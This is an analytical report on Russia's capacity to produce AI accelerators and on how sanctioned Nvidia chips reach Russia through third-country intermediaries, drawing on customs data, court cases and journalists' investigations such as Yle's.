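An Nvidia H100 made at 65 nm would not fit on a 200 mm wafer. The company's GT200 graphics chip, made at 65 nm in 2008, had 1.4 billion transistors on 576 mm². The H100 has about 80 billion, 57 times as many, which at the GT200's density would cover about 33,000 mm². The whole wafer has an area of 31,400 mm². At 90 nm, where each transistor takes up roughly twice the space, the H100 would need about two wafers.

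No lithography machine can print a chip that size in one exposure, so the designer would have to divide it into about 57 chips the size of a GT200. About 36 chips of that size fit on a 200 mm wafer. A common approximation for the yield, the fraction of chips that work, is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area.

At 0.1 defects per cm², a good rate for a mature process, 56% of the chips work. A wafer then yields about 20 good chips, and matching the transistor count of one H100 takes three wafers. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yield falls below 6%, a wafer produces two good chips, and matching an H100 takes 28 wafers. A 25 mm² microcontroller would still have a yield of 88% at the higher defect rate, so a factory with worn machines can make small chips profitably but not large ones. Both defect rates are illustrative, not measurements of Mikron.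 The formula somewhat understates the usable yield because chips with some faulty cores can be sold with those cores switched off, as Nvidia does.

Even if all 57 chips worked, they would draw over 13 kilowatts, based on Nvidia's rating of 236 watts for the graphics card built around one GT200. The fastest version of the H100 draws 700 watts. The 57 chips would also be slower, because signals take longer to pass between chips than within one, and because the GT200 lacks the special circuits for neural networks that Nvidia added later. A modern design at 65 nm could include those circuits, but it couldn't reduce the power draw much.

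The same calculation can be done for 28 nm, Russia's main official target. Nvidia's largest 28 nm chip, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 mm². Ten of them would match an H100's transistor count, and a machine with ten such chips is at least conceivable. If Russia reached 28 nm and also had the memory, it would be about where Nvidia was in 2015.

### Memory, packaging, software and materials

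An H100 can read its high-bandwidth memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second. With the 20-gigabyte model from the earlier example, it can therefore produce at most about 170 tokens per second for a single user. A server CPU with eight channels of ordinary DDR4 memory can read about 200 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about ten tokens per second. A Russian accelerator with the same memory would have the same limit, however fast its processor.

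Russia doesn't make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI accelerators. Each stack of this memory has eight or more chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them, and Russia doesn't even mass-produce ordinary memory chips. A Russian accelerator would need imported memory, which is on the Common High Priority List.

Memory is also a growing obstacle. Ведомости's *Способна ли Россия догнать мировых лидеров рынка «железа» для ИИ* (2026) summarises a review by the Russian RISC-V Alliance, an industry group that promotes an open processor design. The alliance found that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. It also found that the price of high-bandwidth memory, adjusted for capacity and speed, rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025. The alliance concluded that Russia has little chance of catching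 up in general-purpose GPUs for training large models, but has better prospects in specialised inference chips for factories and robots, where low delay and low power consumption matter more than record speed.

Connecting an accelerator's memory to its processor requires CoWoS-type packaging. The two are connected through an interposer, a large piece of silicon with very fine wiring that TSMC has typically made with a 65 nm process. Russia would therefore struggle to make even the H100's interposer, which contains no transistors, with its best production process. Russian companies package simpler chips, but none is known to offer anything comparable to CoWoS.

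Chip design depends on foreign suppliers too. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place transistors and check that the circuit will work. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software, and Western controls cover it. Russian engineers who keep using old copies still need the foundry's design rules, which describe exactly what its machines can print, and a foundry that won't make the chip has no reason to supply them.

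The Russian industry ministry hoped that by the end of 2026 the country would grow its own silicon ingots and cut them into wafers. This is part of a 240 billion rouble ($2.54 billion) programme of 110 research projects, which also covers design software, masks, packaging and lithography. When the programme was launched, Russian companies could make only 12% of the roughly 400 types of tool that the country's chip industry uses, according to Tom's Hardware. Sanctions had raised the cost of important foreign equipment by 40–50%. The goal is to develop Russian replacements for about 70% of equipment and materials by 2030.

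The budget is small for so broad a programme. TSMC spent nearly twelve times as much on plant and equipment in 2024 alone, almost $30 billion, and it buys its tools from suppliers that have already developed them. www1.ru's *Has Russia Lost in Microelectronics?* (2026) reports that the government has since announced a United Microelectronic Company with a budget of 1 trillion roubles. At mid-2026 exchange rates, that is almost $13 billion, which could pay for a respectable factory at an older node if Russia found suppliers willing to sell it the machines. The government has also planned a levy on electronics from September 2026 to raise more money.

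### Official targets and results

Russian governments have set several dates for catching up. The table compares them with the position in late 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm production | End of 2025 | Mikron produces at 90 nm with foreign tools; NM-Tech is still developing its process |
| 130 nm Russian lithography machine | 2026 | Production planned from 2027 |
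| 28 nm production | 2027, later 2030 | No plant |
| 14 nm production | 2030 | No plant, and no mention in the later equipment programme |
| 65 or 90 nm Russian lithography machine | 2030 | Planned |
| EUV machine for chips below 10 nm | 2033–2036 | Research roadmap |

According to Tom's Hardware, Russia retreated from its early targets because they depended on it still being able to buy advanced machines from the world's leading suppliers. The later targets are more modest but not very consistent. If Russia's own lithography reaches only 65 or 90 nm by 2030, a 28 nm plant in the same year would have to use foreign machines.

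Element plans to build a plant for 55–40 nm chips, called the Volga project, in the Innopolis economic zone in Tatarstan. *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (CNews, 2026), based on a presentation by the project's director, reports that Element has chosen a 41-hectare site, agreed the product range with Russian chip designers and found "technology donors" in China. According to *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026), a move to 28 nm would follow in five years. Even if those five years began when the article appeared in June 2026, the move would come in mid-2031, after the revised target. Element hasn't named its Chinese donors, and a Chinese company that supplied a 28 nm line would risk American sanctions.

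The most ambitious plan comes from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its roadmap, which runs from 2026 to 2037, describes EUV machines that differ from ASML's in nearly every important part. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* gives the details. The light would have a wavelength of 11.2 nm and come from xenon plasma instead of droplets of tin, and mirrors of ruthenium and beryllium would focus it. The machines would arrive in three stages:

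- In 2026–2028, a 40 nm machine with two mirrors, which exposes an area of 3 × 3 mm at a time and processes at least five wafers an hour.
- In 2029–2032, a 28 nm machine with four mirrors and a throughput of more than 50 wafers an hour, which might later reach 14 nm.
- In 2033–2036, a six-mirror machine for chips below 10 nm, with a throughput of more than 100 wafers an hour.

This design should be cheaper to maintain because it uses xenon instead of tin droplets, which spray debris around the machine. Its short wavelength also prints fine lines without the water and repeated exposures that 193 nm machines need. A cheap, slow machine might suit a small Russian factory that would never use the full capacity of an ASML machine.

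But nobody else uses 11.2 nm light, so the institute would need new mirrors, polishing equipment, light sources and resist, and could not use the existing supply chain for 13.5 nm. Lee and Kuo's *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* found no evidence that Russia can mass-produce the mirrors or the powerful light sources. ASML began work on EUV in the late 1990s, and even with American, German and Japanese suppliers helping throughout, its customers reached volume production only around 2019. The first Russian stage would also be of little use for accelerators, since a chip the size of an H100 would take about 90 precisely aligned exposures of 3 × 3 mm. Earlier promises also give little reason for confidence. In 2022 Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod announced work on a 7 nm machine, a plan that heise says was implausible even then.

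### Elbrus, Baikal and the loss of TSMC

Russian engineers can design more advanced processors than Russian factories can make. This mattered less before 2022 because Russian design companies could have their chips made in Taiwan.

Russia's two best-known chip families, Elbrus and Baikal, are CPUs. MCST designs Elbrus, which has its own instruction set but can translate programs written for Intel and AMD processors as it runs them. Baikal Electronics uses designs from the British company Arm in its Baikal-M for desktop computers and Baikal-S for servers. Both companies relied on TSMC's factory in Hsinchu, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank. Their customers were largely state bodies with an obligation or a strong incentive to buy Russian. Exovera's *Baikal Chipmaker* (2025) lists Russian Railways and the interior ministry among Baikal's users. Volumes were still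 small. Fudzilla's *Russian plans to build their own chips stalled* (2022) reported that manufacturers supplied 15,000 PCs and 8,000 servers with Elbrus or Baikal chips that year.

Neither family could have replaced Nvidia's accelerators. The most powerful Elbrus design, the 16-core Elbrus-16C, is rated at 1.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 19.5 trillion, or 312 trillion on the 16-bit numbers that AI models mostly use. The Elbrus-16C also needs TSMC's 16 nm process, so MCST can't produce it in Russia.

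The older Russian line of AI chips is NeuroMatrix, from the Moscow research centre Module. It began as signal processors for tasks such as radar and image recognition, which involve the same multiplications and additions as a neural network. The NM6408, from the late 2010s, has 16 NeuroMatrix cores and is rated at about half a trillion 32-bit operations per second, roughly a fortieth of an A100's speed. Making it requires a 28 nm plant, which Russia does not have.

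When TSMC stopped deliveries in 2022, these companies kept their designs but could no longer have them made. Moving to another foundry is slow and expensive because each has its own design rules. Adapting a chip to new rules is only slightly easier than developing a new one, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The think tank also expected most Chinese foundries to refuse the work for fear of American restrictions on their own supplies. Mikron could make the chips only if the designers went back to 90 nm and gave up most of the chips' speed. MCST is waiting for Russian 28 nm plants, which its deputy director for development, Konstantin Trushkin, hopes will appear between 2028 and 2030, according to 3DTested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*.

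### The newer Russian AI chips

Most newer Russian AI chips are for devices, such as cameras and robots, rather than data centres. One example is Altai, a neuromorphic chip from the Novosibirsk company Motive NT, with investment from the security firm Kaspersky. Its circuits imitate nerve cells and save power by doing most of their work only when a signal arrives. Altai is not for training language models. *Russia unveils ‘Altai’ neuromorphic chip to challenge US in low-power AI* (Aris, 2026) lists autonomous systems and machine vision among its intended uses.

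LinQ HX, an accelerator for embedded systems, appeared in July 2026. In CNews' *Резидент ОЭЗ «Технополис Москва» создал ускоритель для нейросетей* (2026), a representative of the Moscow economic zone where its developer is based said that it consists entirely of Russian components and needs no foreign licences. This doesn't establish where the chip was made, because Elbrus and Baikal also counted as Russian processors when TSMC was making them.

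A related product, LinQ HPQ, is one of the few Russian accelerator cards for servers. Ten of them together reach 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, a format used for inference. That is less than two-thirds of the peak speed of a single H100 card, which is rated at about 1,500 trillion in the version that plugs into an ordinary server. It could be enough for a small model that checks video or documents. The 8-bit figure is a poor guide to training performance, because training usually needs more precise numbers.

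Baikal Electronics plans to make AI chips, starting with the Baikal-AI-E1, a counterpart to Nvidia's Jetson Orin embedded module for drones, robots and industrial cameras. At an exhibition in autumn 2026, it demonstrated a processor core for AI that recognised people in real time. According to Dexter (2026), *«Байкал Электроникс» готовит Baikal-AI-E1*, the core still runs on a programmable chip, which engineers can use to test a design before paying to manufacture it. Nobody can measure the final chip's speed or power consumption until a factory has made one. The core already has its own software tools, and Baikal says it can run programs written for Nvidia's CUDA. If so, that would remove a serious obstacle for Russian developers.

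The company has announced the Baikal-AI-D1000 for data centres. www1.ru's *Russian Answer to Nvidia* (2026) gives its planned speed as 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, well above the A100's and about half that of the fastest H100. It would have up to 64 gigabytes of memory and cost about $10,000. These specifications are competitive, but the A100 needed 54 billion transistors at 7 nm to reach a lower speed. The D1000's total processing performance would be 8,000, far above the American threshold, so any foundry with American equipment would need a licence to send finished chips to Russia, even if Baikal were not sanctioned. The specification is best read as describing a chip that Baikal hopes to have made.

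Maxim Maslov, Baikal Electronics' lead developer of AI chips, acknowledged that existing Russian solutions "are niche", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs*.

Sber is trying another approach, a processor that does part of its arithmetic with light. Its quantum technology centre announced a prototype on 30 November 2026. The prototype performs a trillion operations per second, according to CNews' *Новый оптоэлектронный тензорный процессор Сбербанка выполняет 1 трлн операций в секунду* (2026). That is about a three-hundredth of the A100's 16-bit speed. Optical chips don't need the smallest transistors, so they suit Russia's factories better than copies of Nvidia's chips would. Companies elsewhere have worked on optical chips for years but have not displaced electronic accelerators.

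### "Russian" servers with Nvidia chips

Russian companies do build AI servers, and some build them well. RSC, a supercomputer maker, sells a server with eight H100s and two Intel Xeon CPUs in a case about nine centimetres high. Everything in it is liquid-cooled, including the power supplies. *High performance on demand storage for inference support* (Moskovsky, 2026), by RSC's chief executive, describes two of these servers at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. An upgrade in 2024–2025 added them and two RSC storage machines to the Govorun supercomputer.

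RSC contributes the chassis, the cooling and the software that assigns processors and storage to each job. This is serious engineering and saves electricity, but nearly all of the AI arithmetic happens on Nvidia's chips, as it would in a Dell server. RSC also offers an external box that holds up to ten accelerator cards, either Nvidia's H200 or LinQ HPQ, so a buyer cannot tell from the Russian brand which accelerators are inside.

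Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, after it had stopped selling to Russia, and began shipping it that autumn. The 16 H100s in Dubna, and any others in Russia, therefore cannot be pre-war stock.

In October 2026 a government working group on AI infrastructure acknowledged the shortage in a formal proposal to allow foreign GPUs in state information systems and important parts of critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking networks. Russian rules require these systems to use approved domestic combinations of hardware and software. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) gives the lack of domestic GPUs as the reason for the proposal. The group also warned that foreign accelerators may not work properly with Russian software.

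Before buying foreign hardware under this permission, an operator would need the industry ministry to confirm that no equipment in the Russian registers has the necessary performance. It would also have to declare the hardware and agree its security measures with the FSB, the domestic security service. According to *В России хотят разрешить чипы Nvidia для госструктур и критической инфраструктуры* (Jin, 2026), a specialised application may need tens or hundreds of accelerators, while training and running models with hundreds of billions of parameters can take thousands. The digital ministry replied that other agencies would first have to agree and that the change must meet cybersecurity requirements.

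The proposal would lift only a Russian restriction. Nvidia still couldn't sell to these buyers, so a ministry or power company that gained permission would have to find an intermediary, like other Russian buyers. Running critical systems on hardware from a hostile country, with no support from its maker, is also an obvious security risk. The group recommended it anyway, which is stronger evidence of the shortage than any foreign estimate, because Russian officials have a strong incentive to present domestic chips as adequate.

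### Sber, Element and the case for older chips

In January 2026 Sber, one of the main Russian buyers of accelerators before the war, bought 41.9% of Element for 27 billion roubles (about $350 million). Interfax's *Sber buys 41.9% of Element Group for 27 bln rubles* (2026) reports that the investment group Sistema sold its entire 37.6% stake and that the rest came from minority shareholders. The state defence conglomerate Rostec kept 41.66%. Sber then had to make an offer to the remaining shareholders, and by July it had raised its stake to 49.8%, according to Коммерсантъ's *Сбербанк довел почти до 50% долю в «Элементе»* (2026). ComNews' *Сбер прокомментировал увеличение доли в акциях "Элемента"* (2026) reports that Sber's deputy chairman, Taras Skvortsov, said the bank did not plan to take control.

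At the January price, all of Element is worth about 64 billion roubles, or roughly $800 million. The country's biggest chipmaker is therefore worth less than many single factories elsewhere, and its finances are tight. CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reports that Mikron has pledged property and equipment as security for loans of 11.6 billion roubles, most of which refinanced older debt. Sber has more money than Element's previous owner and a strong interest in chips, so it could help pay for the Volga plant. But it can't bring accelerators any sooner, because Mikron's greatest need is for machines that sanctions stop it from buying.

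Element's business makes more sense for products other than AI chips. Nodes from 90 to 250 nm suit microcontrollers, analogue chips and power electronics, where smaller transistors bring little benefit and can even be a drawback, because very thin structures don't withstand high voltages. Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at the company SNDGLOBAL, estimates Russian demand for chips at 90 nm and above at about 30,000 wafers a month. Domestic factories process about 8,000. Even at full capacity, Fab-200 would fill only about two-thirds of the gap. A planner with limited money could sensibly start with these chips, which Russia already needs and can nearly make.

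The armed forces are an important customer for such chips. Rostec's deputy head, Alexander Nazarov, welcomed Sber's investment, and www1.ru's *Chips are needed for airplanes, helicopters and UAVs* (2026) lists aircraft and drones among the uses of Element's products. Much of the electronics in a weapon regulates power, reads sensors or moves a control surface. For these parts, withstanding years of heat and vibration matters more than speed.

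But not every chip in a weapon can be made on older nodes. heise reports that researchers found Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nm and finer in misfired Russian cruise missiles. Image recognition on a drone needs even more computing power, and Samsung makes the Jetson Orin, the module that Baikal hopes to match, at 8 nm. Russia therefore has to import the chip that identifies a drone's target, even though its factories can make the one that drives the motor.

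## How restricted chips reach Russia through intermediaries

Nvidia, AMD and Intel stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, so any of their chips that have arrived since then passed through at least one other owner. Customs records, criminal cases and resellers' advertisements point to much the same chain. A manufacturer or distributor lawfully sells the goods to a trading company in a third country, which ships them to a Russian importer. The importer usually passes them on to someone else.

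### From the first sale to the final user

The first sale is usually legal and unremarkable. Most microchips need an export licence only for a few countries, such as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Kossek and Stewart, 2024, *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*). The sale leaves an invoice, an export declaration and, for a server, serial numbers and a warranty. The seller is best placed to notice something odd, such as a month-old company ordering fifty servers, but it deals only with its own customer. Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* describes a Finnish Customs investigation of a company in eastern Finland. The company bought processors and other components in the United States, Europe and China, and an American distributor would have seen an order from an EU country.

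A trading company then buys the goods. The Finnish company resold its components to firms in the EU and Hong Kong, and customs officers suspect that it also sent some directly to Russia. Kossek and Stewart describe the remaining suppliers of the most sensitive chips as "an ever-evolving cast of ephemeral trading companies", mainly in Hong Kong and mainland China. Win Key, Pixel Devices, Tordan Industry and IMAXChip were among the biggest. All four are in Hong Kong and are now under US Treasury sanctions.

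A resale of this kind leaves an invoice between two private companies, an entry in a company register and a payment. The bank is the party most likely to notice the resale, because it can see money from Russia reaching a firm that has just paid for electronics. A representative of Fplus, a Russian IT group, blamed payment problems for a drop in processor purchases, according to www1.ru's *В 2024 году импорт американских процессоров Intel в Россию упал* (2024).

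Freight companies and customs officers handle the shipment's waybill and another export declaration. Hong Kong enforces only UN sanctions, so an exporter there can name Russia as the destination without breaking local law. An exporter in the EU can't, and some have allegedly declared that goods were only crossing Russia on their way elsewhere. Willkie's *Finnish Customs recommends prosecution of company suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) describes a Finnish company that declared 135 trucks and 29 trailers as bound for Kazakhstan or Turkey. Investigators confirmed that a Russian reseller had cleared them through customs in Russia. Militarnyi's *Finnish companies suspected of supplying almost 3500 UAVs to Russia* describes another Finnish case, in which the declarations for almost 3,500 drones also listed Russia as a transit country.

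Neither of these cases involved AI hardware, but they show why a declared destination of Kazakhstan is weak evidence that the goods went there. Russian import records showed where the trucks went, but EU customs officers don't normally see those records. They can still inspect the cargo. Finnish Customs has stopped shipments of computers, hard drives and other electronics, and reported about 250 preliminary inquiries into suspected sanctions violations. The chance of finding AI hardware in an inspection depends partly on its size, since a server with eight H100s weighs over 100 kilograms while an embedded module fits in a coat pocket.

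In Russia, the importer files a declaration listing its own name, the sender's name, a description of the goods and their value. Russian customs officers therefore see more than anyone else in the chain, but they have no reason to object. Many importers are front companies that only buy electronics. Kossek and Stewart found that new ones appear soon after Western governments sanction the old ones.

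Screening Russian buyers against a sanctions list misses most of them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* examined purchases of Tier 1 chips from Chinese companies up to the start of 2024. Of the 50 largest Russian importers, 15 were under sanctions. Sanctioned companies imported about $218 million worth, roughly 15% of the total, so a supplier that refused every listed buyer could still have served the other 85%.

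The last sale, from importer to user, takes place inside Russia, and outsiders rarely see the invoice or tax record. Most of what is known about final users therefore comes from the hardware itself. The 16 H100s in Dubna are public knowledge because the company that built the servers wrote about them, and Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia modules in the wreckage of Russian weapons. If the manufacturer kept the record, a serial number can sometimes connect such a find to the first lawful buyer, but the companies in between may have closed by then.

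### Russia's legalisation of parallel imports

Until 2022, importers also faced legal risk within Russia, because trademark law allowed a brand owner to block imports of its own genuine goods if it had first sold them abroad. Distributors with exclusive rights to a brand used this rule to keep out cheaper supplies from other countries.

On 29 March 2022, the Russian government issued a decree that allowed the industry ministry to list brands and types of goods that could be imported without the trademark owner's consent. The ministry published its first list that spring, and in June parliament passed a law protecting importers of listed goods from trademark claims. Counterfeits remain illegal, but importers can bring in genuine listed goods, such as a graphics card that its maker sold in Dubai or Shenzhen.

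The change has no effect on American or European export law, but it lets an importer declare a server under its real name, pay the value-added tax and give the customer proper papers. A bank or a state institute needs those papers for its accounts, and would find it hard to buy a cluster from a seller who could not provide them.

Buyers still pay more, because every intermediary adds a margin. Kossek and Stewart found that the declared value of Russia's Tier 1 chip imports rose after the invasion while their weight fell slightly, which suggests that buyers were paying more per chip. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that parallel imports could solve Russia's growing shortage of computing power. That seems right if Russia wanted to keep up with American clusters, but a buyer who needed only a few dozen servers might have managed quite well.

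### The Yle investigation

On 5 December 2026, the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an investigation by its MOT team into this trade in Nvidia products (Petryszyn, *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*, 2026). The journalists used customs records from February 2022 onwards and found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products. *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (nra.lv, 2026) reports that most of the goods were already on EU or US sanctions lists when they were exported.

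More than 300 companies supplied the goods, and most of them appear in the records only once. The average per company was about €330,000, a little more than the price of one server with eight H100s, though a few large suppliers may well account for much of the total. A company with a single delivery could be a front set up for one order or an ordinary dealer that made one sale. Nearly 80 of the suppliers were eventually put on US or EU sanctions lists. Sanctioning a company after a delivery can only prevent later ones, and most of these companies made just one.

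Most of the suppliers are registered in China, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026). Others operated through the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and at least one consignment came from Turkey. None of these five countries has joined the Western sanctions. Until 19 November 2026, a Thai dealer could usually import an H100 without an American licence.

Some deliveries passed through the EU, and Yle named two Finnish companies involved. Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, near Helsinki, sent Nvidia chips at least once from Finland to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, faces charges of violating sanctions and denies them.

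The records list the other company, Finnlife, as the delivery agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment to Mayak. Such agents normally handle customs papers and arrange transport. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, the cargo came from Turkey, and Finnlife is in Pyhtää, on Finland's south coast. Finnlife had worked closely with Luminor on trade with Russia, and Mayak was already a customer.

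Finnlife's owner had earlier told the journalists by email that the company had not violated sanctions, that customs authorities in EU countries had cleared all its cargo under the applicable law, and that the goods were not on the sanctions lists. This general defence does not settle whether the Turkish shipment complied with sanctions. Customs offices clear most cargo based on its paperwork, so clearance does not prove that the contents were allowed. Finnlife's listing as agent also does not prove that the company knew what was in the boxes.

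In an earlier investigation, in January 2024, the broadcaster Yle used customs data to identify at least 20 Finland-based companies that exported high-tech goods to Russia or arranged such sales (The Moscow Times, 2024). Nine of their Russian customers had links to the defence industry or the intelligence services. The goods included sensors, diesel engines and fuel pumps, so the 2026 investigation appears to describe a new line of goods in an established trade.

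Nvidia did not respond when Yle asked how it checks who ultimately receives its products and how it keeps those products out of Russia. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the site in July 2025 it would cut off any distributor of its Jetson embedded modules that it found to be violating US export controls. That commitment covers Nvidia's own distributors, but the companies in the customs records may have bought from a distributor's customer or a later reseller.

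According to a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*, American law requires Nvidia to check who uses its products. The law does not require the company to track every graphics card through every resale.

Pritchard (2026), in *Yle Says Over €100 Million in Nvidia Products Reached Russia*, points out that headlines about Yle's investigation added a dollar figure, GPUs and a supply chain leading to missiles, none of which is in Yle's text. The "$108 million" that many outlets gave appears to be a conversion of Yle's round figure in euros, so it is no more precise than the original. A Ukrainian database of recovered components shows that Russian weapons have contained Nvidia parts, but it does not link any particular delivery in the customs records to any particular missile.

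### Offers from Malaysia and Hong Kong

Yle's total covers all kinds of Nvidia products. Some of the evidence about the newest data-centre accelerators comes from their sellers. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, which analyses Chinese business data, identifies several Chinese companies that advertise Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on public Telegram channels.

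One of them is Foshan Runli Technology, or Runli Tech, from the southern Chinese city of Foshan. It also sells servers through Alibaba and has run a Russian-language Telegram channel since July 2023. On 12 October 2026, it advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300, an accelerator two generations newer than the H100. According to the post, the servers were in Malaysia and were to be shipped to Hong Kong, and from there to Russia or elsewhere.

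At the usual eight accelerators per server, the advertised servers would contain 640 B300s. Each B300 performs about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so together they would come close to the combined speed of the six AI supercomputers that Yandex, Sber and MTS had taken two years to install before the war.

An advertisement doesn't prove that any servers were delivered. Resellers often offer goods they don't yet own and look for stock once they have a customer, and several companies could be listing the same 80 servers. However, WireScreen found trade records of Runli Tech shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. The records show that the company does business with Russia, but "servers" could mean anything from B300 machines to ordinary office servers. Runli Tech declined to comment.

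Other posts show how the seller sees its legal position. One offered two servers, each with eight H200s (an H100 successor with more memory), and promised official import into Russia with customs clearance, value-added tax and full documents. On 19 November, the day the new American licence requirement for Malaysia took effect, Runli Tech warned readers that they could no longer count on legally re-exporting GPUs from Malaysian or Hong Kong warehouses. Sending them on from there to Russia had already required an American licence before that date.

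Runli Tech is not the only such seller. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper he sells to Russians and Iranians. Such admissions are useful evidence because a seller has little to gain from inventing Russian customers while American officials are watching, but they don't include quantities.

### Where customs data come from

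Estimates of how many restricted chips reach Russia come mainly from customs data. The Russian customs service confirmed to www1.ru that it had suspended publication of foreign trade information, so journalists and researchers use two other sources. One is the export statistics of Russia's trading partners, which governments report to the UN's Comtrade database as monthly or yearly totals by customs code. The other is individual Russian import declarations, which journalists and researchers get from leaks or from companies that collect and sell trade records.

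A customs declaration can give the date, importer, sender, brand, model, weight and value of a single shipment. Yle was able to name Luminor and Mayak because of this detail. Since the import is legal in Russia, an importer who wants a tax-deductible invoice has good reason to declare the goods. Not all Russian data is this detailed. Bloomberg obtained classified statistics showing that more than half of the chips entering Russia were under sanctions, but those figures did not include the exporter or the place of purchase, according to the Finnish electronics site ETN.

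Partner countries' export data can suggest that the controls worked even when Russian import records suggest the opposite. Kossek and Stewart compared the two for the Tier 1 chips on the common high priority list. Partner countries reported that exports to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of the pre-war level, but Russian records showed imports rising from $50–150 million a month in 2020–2021 to almost $300 million in December 2023.

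Part of the gap between export figures and Russian import figures arises because a chip sent from Europe to Hong Kong counts as an export to Hong Kong, even if it is soon sent on to Russia. Markups also contribute, because the Russian importer declares the price it paid, which includes every intermediary's margin. The Russian figures are therefore a better guide to whether goods arrived, but a rise in declared value does not mean an equal rise in the number of chips.

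### How the records mislead

Russian declarations often list both the country a shipment left from and the country of the company that sold it, and these can differ. In some of the data that Kossek and Stewart used, imports from Hong Kong fell sharply starting in March 2023, while Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and even the United States seemed to take its place. When they sorted the same records by the supplier's address, they found that Hong Kong companies still supplied almost all of these imports. An apparent new route into Russia may therefore be an existing supplier shipping from a different country.

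The brand field is just as unreliable. Intel, AMD, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments accounted for 60.6% of Russia's Tier 1 imports in 2022 and 40.5% in 2023. But more importers left the brand blank in 2023, so some of the apparent fall is probably due to American chips whose brand wasn't recorded.

The brand field is even less reliable for AI hardware, because a server carries the name of the company that built it. According to TechSpot, an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, most of them with H100s, for about $300 million. Those shipments alone are worth almost three times Yle's figure of "more than €100 million" for all Nvidia products since 2022. The most likely explanation is that Yle counted goods declared as Nvidia products, which would leave out accelerators inside Dell or Supermicro machines. If so, Yle's total is a minimum, and the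 true value may be much higher.

The description on a customs declaration can hide processors even when it names the brand. Russian customs recorded imports of only 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. Yet Rikor, a Russian computer maker, told the newspaper Kommersant that it had bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, over three times Russia's official total. An industry executive suggested that declarations often left out the word "processor". Rikor may also have bought from stocks already in Russia, or exaggerated to seem well supplied to customers, but these explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

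In August 2024, www1.ru reported imports of 20,000 Intel and 17,000 AMD processors for the first four months of the year. Their sum, 37,000, matches the official number for the whole year, so both reports can be correct only if importers declared no Intel or AMD processors from May to December. More likely, one of the reports has the period wrong or the records stop in the spring.

The processors imported in 2024 had a total declared value of 439 million roubles, or about 11,900 roubles (roughly $130) each. That is the price of a cheap desktop processor, while server models cost thousands of dollars. Either nearly all the recorded imports were for desktops and laptops, or the importers declared less than they paid to reduce the tax due at the border.

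Some goods enter Russia without appearing in customs records. Recorded deliveries of Western industrial equipment to Russia fell more than tenfold in 2024, and The Insider, an investigative outlet, suggests that some importers may have stopped declaring what they brought in. A fall in recorded deliveries can therefore reflect better enforcement, less money or better concealment. Customs records are more reliable for confirming that a shipment took place than for ruling one out.

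### What €100 million of Nvidia products could be

The amount of AI compute that Yle's total represents depends heavily on which products were shipped. Nvidia sells embedded modules for robots and drones, graphics cards for gaming computers, and accelerators for data centres. Customs records can list all of them under the same brand. The table compares one product of each kind and shows how many units $108 million would buy. It uses launch prices for the module (in its developer kit) and the graphics card. For the accelerator, the H100, it uses the average price of the Indian company's servers.

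| | Jetson AGX Orin | GeForce RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Embedded module | Graphics card | Data-centre accelerator |
| Memory | Up to 64 GB, shared with the CPU | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Maximum power | 60 watts | 450 watts | 700 watts |
| Fast direct link to other accelerators | No | No | Yes |
| Approximate price | $2,000 | $1,600 | $34,000, including its share of a server |
| Number for $108 million | 54,000 | 67,500 | 3,200 |

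If the whole sum had been spent on H100 servers, it would have bought 3,200 accelerators, which together would have about twice the 16-bit speed of the six pre-war supercomputers combined and could train large models. The same money spent on modules would equip tens of thousands of drones or robots but add almost nothing to Russia's training capacity.

Graphics cards fall in between. An RTX 4090 is fast enough to fall under American AI chip controls, and its 24 gigabytes of memory can just hold the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Researchers also train small models on such cards. Joining thousands of them for a large training run is much harder because they lack fast direct links to each other. Many of the cards also go to gamers.

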